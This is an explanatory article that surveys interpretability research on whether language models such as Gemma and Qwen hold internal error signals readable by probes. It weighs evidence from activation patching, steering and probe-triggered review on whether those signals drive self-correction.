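The token probabilities barely predicted which wrong answers Gemma would reject. Stated confidence was a better predictor, and the probe was far better still. Gemma's verdict was apparently more or less settled before it was prompted for one. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B gave similar results.

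These scores measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, which was often wrong. The probe's output correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

Kumaran and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which revisions would succeed. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, the probe scored 0.614, while stated confidence and the other outward measures together scored 0.475, no better than chance. The researchers conclude that Gemma's activations contain information about whether the model has the knowledge to fix an error.

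The evidence for this is stronger in a second task, in which Gemma classified how two sentences were related and the probe scored 0.862. But that task has only three possible answers, and a probe trained on either task was close to useless on the other. If Gemma has a signal of which errors it can fix, the signal seems to differ for each kind of problem.

### Restoring and removing the signal

To find out whether the activations at the line break affect the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues first replaced the tokens of the answer with averages from other questions, so that Gemma could no longer identify the answer. Its ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, measured by the standard statistic *d*′, fell from 1.17 to 0.09. A *d*′ of zero means no ability to distinguish them.

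They then restored the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, and left the answer scrambled. This raised *d*′ to 0.89, a recovery of

(0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09) ≈ 74%

Restoring the activations at that one position is therefore enough to recover most of Gemma's error detection. Yet nothing changed when the researchers left the answer intact and averaged out only the activations at the line break, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Averaging out that token at layer 27 left *d*′ at 0.82, and averaging out both positions left it at 0.31. But the last token also carries part of the answer, so averaging it out may damage more than the error signal.

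Probes could also read the verdict from slightly later tokens, but restoring the activations there had no effect, so only some of the places where the verdict was readable influenced what Gemma did.

All these interventions changed whether Gemma detected errors. The researchers didn't measure the effect on its second answers, so the evidence linking the signal to correction is that Gemma usually revised the answers it had rejected.

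### Introspection or a second look

Kumaran and colleagues describe stated confidence as a partial readout of a richer internal evaluation. On this reading, Gemma has introspective access to its evaluation but expresses only some of it in words. In an earlier experiment that supports this reading, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*) copied the activations at the line break from questions where Gemma was unsure into questions where it was confident. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Its stated confidence therefore depends on an internal state that a reader of the text can't see.

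The other reading is that Gemma is only checking how well an answer fits a question, as it could for anyone's answer. Kumaran and colleagues themselves compare the check to recognition. You may be unable to recall an actor's name but still know that the one you just suggested is wrong. The researchers also gave Gemma another model's wrong answers to 1,929 of the questions.

| Wrong answer | Approved by Gemma | *d*′ |
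|---|---|---|
| Gemma's own | 59% | 1.78 |
| Planted, plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| Planted, on the right topic but clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| Planted, unrelated to the question | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma evidently doesn't need to have produced an answer to detect that it is wrong. But this doesn't show that Gemma is worse at judging its own work, because its own errors fall on questions that are hard for it, while most of the planted errors were on questions it could answer. The prompt also called the planted answers "The candidate's answer" instead of "Your answer", and other models reject more claims when the claims appear to come from someone else.

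The design of the main experiment favors the second reading. Gemma judged its answers in a new prompt, so the activations from producing them were gone. The activations at the line break came from reading the question and the answer, and another model with the same knowledge could presumably have made the same check. Researchers could test this by having two equally knowledgeable models judge both their own and each other's answers. If each judged its own answers more accurately, that would be evidence of privileged access.

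The two readings are partly compatible. Gemma seems to evaluate the answer by rereading it and then to report that evaluation, which is an internal state. But the evaluation is about the answer and contains nothing about why Gemma got the question wrong, so even a perfect report of it would not meet the strong claim's requirements.

A model's reported confidence may track whether it will stand by its answer more than whether the answer is right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Their confidence generally predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness. In Gemma 4 31B, probes on the activations just after the answer scored 0.94 when predicting the later decision and only 0.66 when predicting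 correctness.

Kumaran also steered Gemma 4 with a pattern specific to stated confidence, which changed how often the model withheld its answers. A model's stated confidence therefore seems to reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer. This readiness is a real internal state but a poor error signal, because a model can be ready to stand by a wrong answer.

### Two checking mechanisms

In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) traced how four small models check simple sums. Each problem required adding two single-digit numbers and came with a worked solution, which the model had to judge valid or invalid. A faulty solution might say that 5 + 8 = 16 and then conclude that Jane has 13 apples. Three of the four models usually judged such solutions correctly.

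The four models looked for errors largely by comparing digits. A few attention heads respond to whether the result given in the sum matches the figure in the conclusion. If the solution said that 5 + 8 = 16 and that Jane has 16 apples, the figures matched and the models usually missed the error. Qwen2.5 1.5B correctly judged both the faulty solution and its correct counterpart in only 12.4% of cases, yet all four models could work out the right sum every time. A model that relied on this check would also approve the pencil calculation, which states that 240 + 96 = 236 and then uses 236.

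The models seem to miss these errors because they check the figures before they have computed the correct sum. They compare the figures in their middle layers, but probes could find the correct sum only in later layers. When Bertolazzi and colleagues copied activations from layer 22 of Qwen back into layer 1, its accuracy on these errors improved by around 81%.

This is good support for the idea behind the weak claim, because comparing two copies of the same wrong figure doesn't test whether the figure is right. But these models have fewer than four billion parameters, and the researchers inserted the errors. A larger model that reasons in writing can also write out the sum again, which makes the result available to every layer when it processes the next token.

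In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to combine given numbers into a target and studied how it checks its attempts. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, for example, the model calculates that 40 − 14 + 20 is 46, writes that this isn't 28, and continues until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20. Switching off as few as three of the network's 576 attention heads stopped it from recognising a correct solution. Adding a pattern from a probe to its activations could make it label a wrong attempt as correct.

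In this model, the internal signal clearly affects whether the search continues. The attention heads that matter for this check attend to the target number in the prompt, so the check compares the model's result with a number any reader can see. But most problems don't state the result the model has to reach.

### Signals during reasoning

The probes on Gemma predicted the model's own verdict. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether the intermediate answers in a reasoning model's chain of thought are correct. Most of the probes scored above 0.7, and the best scored over 0.9. The probes worked less well on unfamiliar material. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a probe trained on competition mathematics scored 0.84 on similar problems and 0.63 on logic problems.

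The researchers then stopped this model's reasoning as soon as the probe gave a high probability that it had reached the right answer. The model wrote about 24% less text, and its accuracy hardly changed (88.2% instead of 88.6%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model has information about correctness that it doesn't fully use. That seems right, but the unused information here was that an answer was already correct, so stopping early shortened the reasoning without fixing any errors.

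Probes can also detect errors that a model does not report. When Yuan and colleagues prompted a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to rate its confidence in its solutions out of five, its ratings averaged 4.87 for right solutions and 4.55 for wrong ones. A probe distinguished them with a score of 0.95. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports scores above 0.91 for planted errors, even for types of error absent from the probe's training data. The paper claims only that the information can be read from the model, not that the model uses it when generating text.

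### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can sometimes detect a model's errors from internal patterns that the model itself may not use to correct them. The probe is trained on thousands of examples labelled right or wrong, whereas the model may never have learned that a certain pattern accompanies its own mistakes.

The pattern may also be a sign of something else, such as a hard problem. Yuan and colleagues had the 3-billion-parameter model attempt each problem 12 times and used the probe to choose the best attempt. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe did slightly worse than a random choice. A probe that mainly detects hard problems would score well across a test but help little in choosing between attempts at the same problem. The probe must detect more than difficulty, because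 it tended to give wrong attempts higher error scores than right attempts at the same problem. However, only 13 to 24 problems per model had attempts of both kinds.

Their other interventions failed too. Subtracting the error pattern from the activations raised accuracy by four points at most. Copying activations from successful attempts into failed ones often lowered accuracy, in one setting to zero. These results don't establish Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that the signal has no causal role, because activations taken from one text may not fit another. A more informative result is that accuracy rose by only one point when the researchers asked the models to revise exactly those answers that were wrong. At least one of 12 attempts was right on about 90% of the problems, so a perfect error signal would have helped a great deal in choosing between attempts. It did little when a model had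 to revise an answer it had already given.

A pattern can also affect a model's accuracy without serving as an error signal. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually got right but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe found a pattern that distinguished these failures from others with 71.6% accuracy, about five points better than always guessing the more common kind. None of 29 ways of steering the model with such patterns reliably raised its accuracy. But erasing the pattern lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random patterns had almost no effect. Liu infers that the pattern is entangled with the computation that answers the question, so steering it disrupts good reasoning along with bad.

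*A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) mentions two similar cases, one about hallucinations and one about deciding which patients need urgent care. In both, researchers could detect problems from a model's activations but had trouble correcting them by altering those activations.

*Legible Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to recall one of six pairings from earlier in the prompt after 256 tokens of distracting text. A probe read the pairing from the activations. Whenever this reading differed from the model's output, the researchers wrote it back into the network, without using the correct answer. In the six models that had scored below 85%, accuracy rose by an average of 22 percentage points, although the method also made some right answers wrong.

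The difference probably arises because these activations often held the replacement answer, while an error signal shows only that an answer needs changing. The late layers that Bertolazzi and colleagues connected to the check often held the replacement answer too.

### Letting software raise the alarm

Yuan and colleagues compare their signal to a thermometer, which can register a fever but can't cure it. Such signals can still be useful for deciding when to intervene, and some researchers use them this way. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) studied models that miscount objects in pictures. Steering could change the counts, but the results depended on the strength of the steering and on the pictures. The researchers therefore used a probe to decide when a model should reconsider its answer. The better the probe predicted errors, the more accuracy improved.

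*Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) used a simpler signal, the probabilities the model assigned to candidate tokens. When these indicated low confidence over a stretch of reasoning, software paused the model and asked it to review what it had written. Qwen3 8B then solved 83.3% of the problems from the 2025 AIME competition. It solved only two fewer problems (76.7%) when the software sent it back to the previous sentence without asking for a review, and only three fewer (73.3%) when the software discarded the attempt.

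In both cases, the information comes from inside the model, but software reads it and decides what to do. Models can respond to such a warning once it is in the text. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, four models rated how likely they were to be on track as they reasoned. Their own ratings rarely reflected their errors, but the models responded to ratings the researchers inserted at the point of the error. These models could not reliably put the signal in their activations into words.

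### What the weak claim still needs

Gemma seems to have the partly independent error signal that the weak claim requires, because it sometimes rejects an answer made up of the tokens it had given the highest probability. But the independence is limited, since Gemma approved about two-thirds of its wrong answers. Presumably, the false information that produced those answers also led Gemma to approve them.

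Showing that correction depends on the signal is harder. Lee and colleagues disabled a check by altering the network, but only in a model trained for one game. The critique vector changed how often models recovered from errors, but most of those errors were planted. In the trivia experiment, where the errors were Gemma's own, the researchers altered only the verdict.

They could extend that experiment by averaging out the activations at both the line break and the last token of the answer while Gemma writes its second answer. To check that this didn't simply hide the first answer, they would also need a condition in which Gemma answers again without seeing it. If these fresh answers also reached 79.2%, the improvement would not require an error signal. If they stayed near 75.5%, and Gemma's revisions stopped helping once the signal was removed, this would be the best evidence so far for the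 weak claim.
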